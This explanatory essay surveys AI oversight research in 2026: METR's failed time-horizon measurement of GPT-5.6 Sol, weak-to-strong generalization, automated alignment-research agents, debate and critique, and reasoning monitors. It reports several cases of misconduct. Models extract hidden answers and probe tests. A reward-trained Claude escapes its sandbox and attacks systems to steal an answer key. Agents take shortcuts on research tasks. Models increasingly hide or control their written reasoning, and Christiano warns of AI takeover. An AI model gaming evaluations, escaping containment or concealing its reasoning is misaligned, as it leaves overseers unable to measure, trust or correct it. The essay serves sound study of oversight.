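In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that it could not get a usable measurement of the model's time horizon. The time horizon, one of METR's main measurements, is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests.

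| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The evaluation doesn't show what caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

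In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model with RL on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and then went much further in simulated tests, breaking out of its sandbox and attacking other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. When a test had no obvious grader, the trained model appeared well behaved, so ordinary checks of its behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Because the researchers chose the flawed environments deliberately, the experiment does not show how often the same thing happens in normal training.

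Christiano now sees a much larger danger in this kind of training. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the lectures as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In an introduction, the host Rob Wiblin explains part of the argument, which is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

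Christiano puts the risk at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes that precautions will make it much lower. He says that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports any particular number. His forecast is an expert's judgement. The evidence of cheating supports its first step better than the later ones, in which models would have to seek control and be able to take it.

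### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

Human supervision may still work if a model can learn what people want from labels that are often wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labeled a set of examples, and a larger pretrained model trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained the large model on the true labels to estimate the best it could do.

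The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level to that limit:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong limit} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the strong model's limit is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 75%. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0. The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the limit is small. With a supervisor at 78% and the same limit, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 50 percentage points.

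The supervisor's labels are fixed and only 60% correct, but the student can be more accurate than that because it does not fit them perfectly. Pretraining has already taught it something about the task, so the labels mainly have to show which task the supervisor intends. A student that matched every label would also reproduce the errors, as the ceiling argument predicts.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. If $w$ is the supervisor's label, $p$ is the student's prediction and $\hat p$ is that prediction rounded to a definite answer, the loss is

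$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \hat p)$$

where CE is the same log loss as in SFT. Suppose the student thinks that a statement is true, the supervisor labels it false, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The two terms together act like a single label that gives "true" a probability of 75%, so the student can keep its answer. The target now moves with the student's beliefs.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In some settings the extra term made little difference or lowered the score. Like other forms of self-judgement, it can also reinforce mistakes the student is already confident about.

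Later work has tried to use weak supervision more selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the student to estimate whether it can already answer a question, and leaves out weak labels that might do harm. It reports better results than methods that always use weak labels, but also that existing methods remain far from recovering strong models' full abilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervisors are also less consistent on unfamiliar data. Its method combines several supervisors and adjusts their weights during training, and the student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one it was.

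Small models are an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. A small model's errors may act as noise in a larger model's training, whereas people share misconceptions that a strong model could learn to predict and reproduce. The student in these tests was also trained on much human text about the tasks, and such text may not help with work no person has done.

### Claude agents on the same problem

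In 2026, Anthropic had its own models research the weak-to-strong problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses.

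Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, which amounted to 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. When the researchers applied the agents' best method to other tasks, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code. Another successful method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results on code.

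One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and combines its labels with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time picks B. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A are

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.6} = 2.67$$

which is a probability of 73%. The unreliable label lowers the student's confidence but does not reverse its answer.

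This method did not transfer to a much larger model. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, it added 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they did not draw those preferences out well, and they tried only one way of doing so.

The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, which a supervisor of superhuman models would not have. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, although the result in mathematics suggests that the best method did not simply fit one test. Researchers can't calculate a PGR at all where nobody knows the right answers.

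Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that some agents cheated on the research. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the supervisor. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off which ones worked. Both tricks gave correct answers without showing how to learn from a weak supervisor. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concludes that the hardest part of such research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and that people still need to inspect the results and the methods.

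### Help for the human judge

A different approach is to improve the supervisor's judgement. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. If one model's thousand-step argument contains a false step, the other model needs only to point to it, and the judge can check that step without reading the rest. In critique, a model lists the faults in an answer before a person judges it. People can also divide a task into parts small enough to check, but they still have to check that the parts fit together. They have the least to check when a proof is written in Lean, because the software verifies the proof and they need to confirm only that the theorem is stated as they intended.

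A judge can do worse with bad help than with none. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and an unaided judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the answers the judge accepts are right. Good critiques would raise this figure by helping the judge reject more wrong answers. But suppose misleading critiques persuade the judge to accept only 50% of the right answers, while it still accepts 60% of the wrong ones. The figure then falls to about 45%, below the 50% the judge would get by accepting every answer.

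*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found this pattern when weaker models criticised the work of stronger ones. Helpful critiques improved the strong model's answers even when they gave only a general direction for revision, but misleading critiques could be worse than none. Training on critiques also kept improving the strong model on tests of reasoning and alignment. The paper argues that a weak supervisor can comment on an answer more easily than it can label or judge one correctly.

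Anthropic's study found a less encouraging result. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, one of which used RL to train the strong model to write critiques for the weak supervisor. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on the chat task. This is weak evidence about how much critiques could help human judges, because the figure comes from two small models after a week of tuning, and the supervisor was far less capable than a person.

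Christiano expects people to need this help soon. He predicts that large parts of AI development will become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). The AI reviewers might also hide what they are doing.

### Reading a model's reasoning

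Supervisors can sometimes catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites a finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning could flag many of these cases but would need other evidence for the rest.

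Visible reasoning has since become a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for that model, refers to "severe problems with monitorability".

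Developers can also make the problem worse by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, which may teach it to leave out its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this, and finds it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. A later model that appeared to cheat less might be more honest, or it might only be better at avoiding detection. METR says outside evaluators cannot tell which by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.
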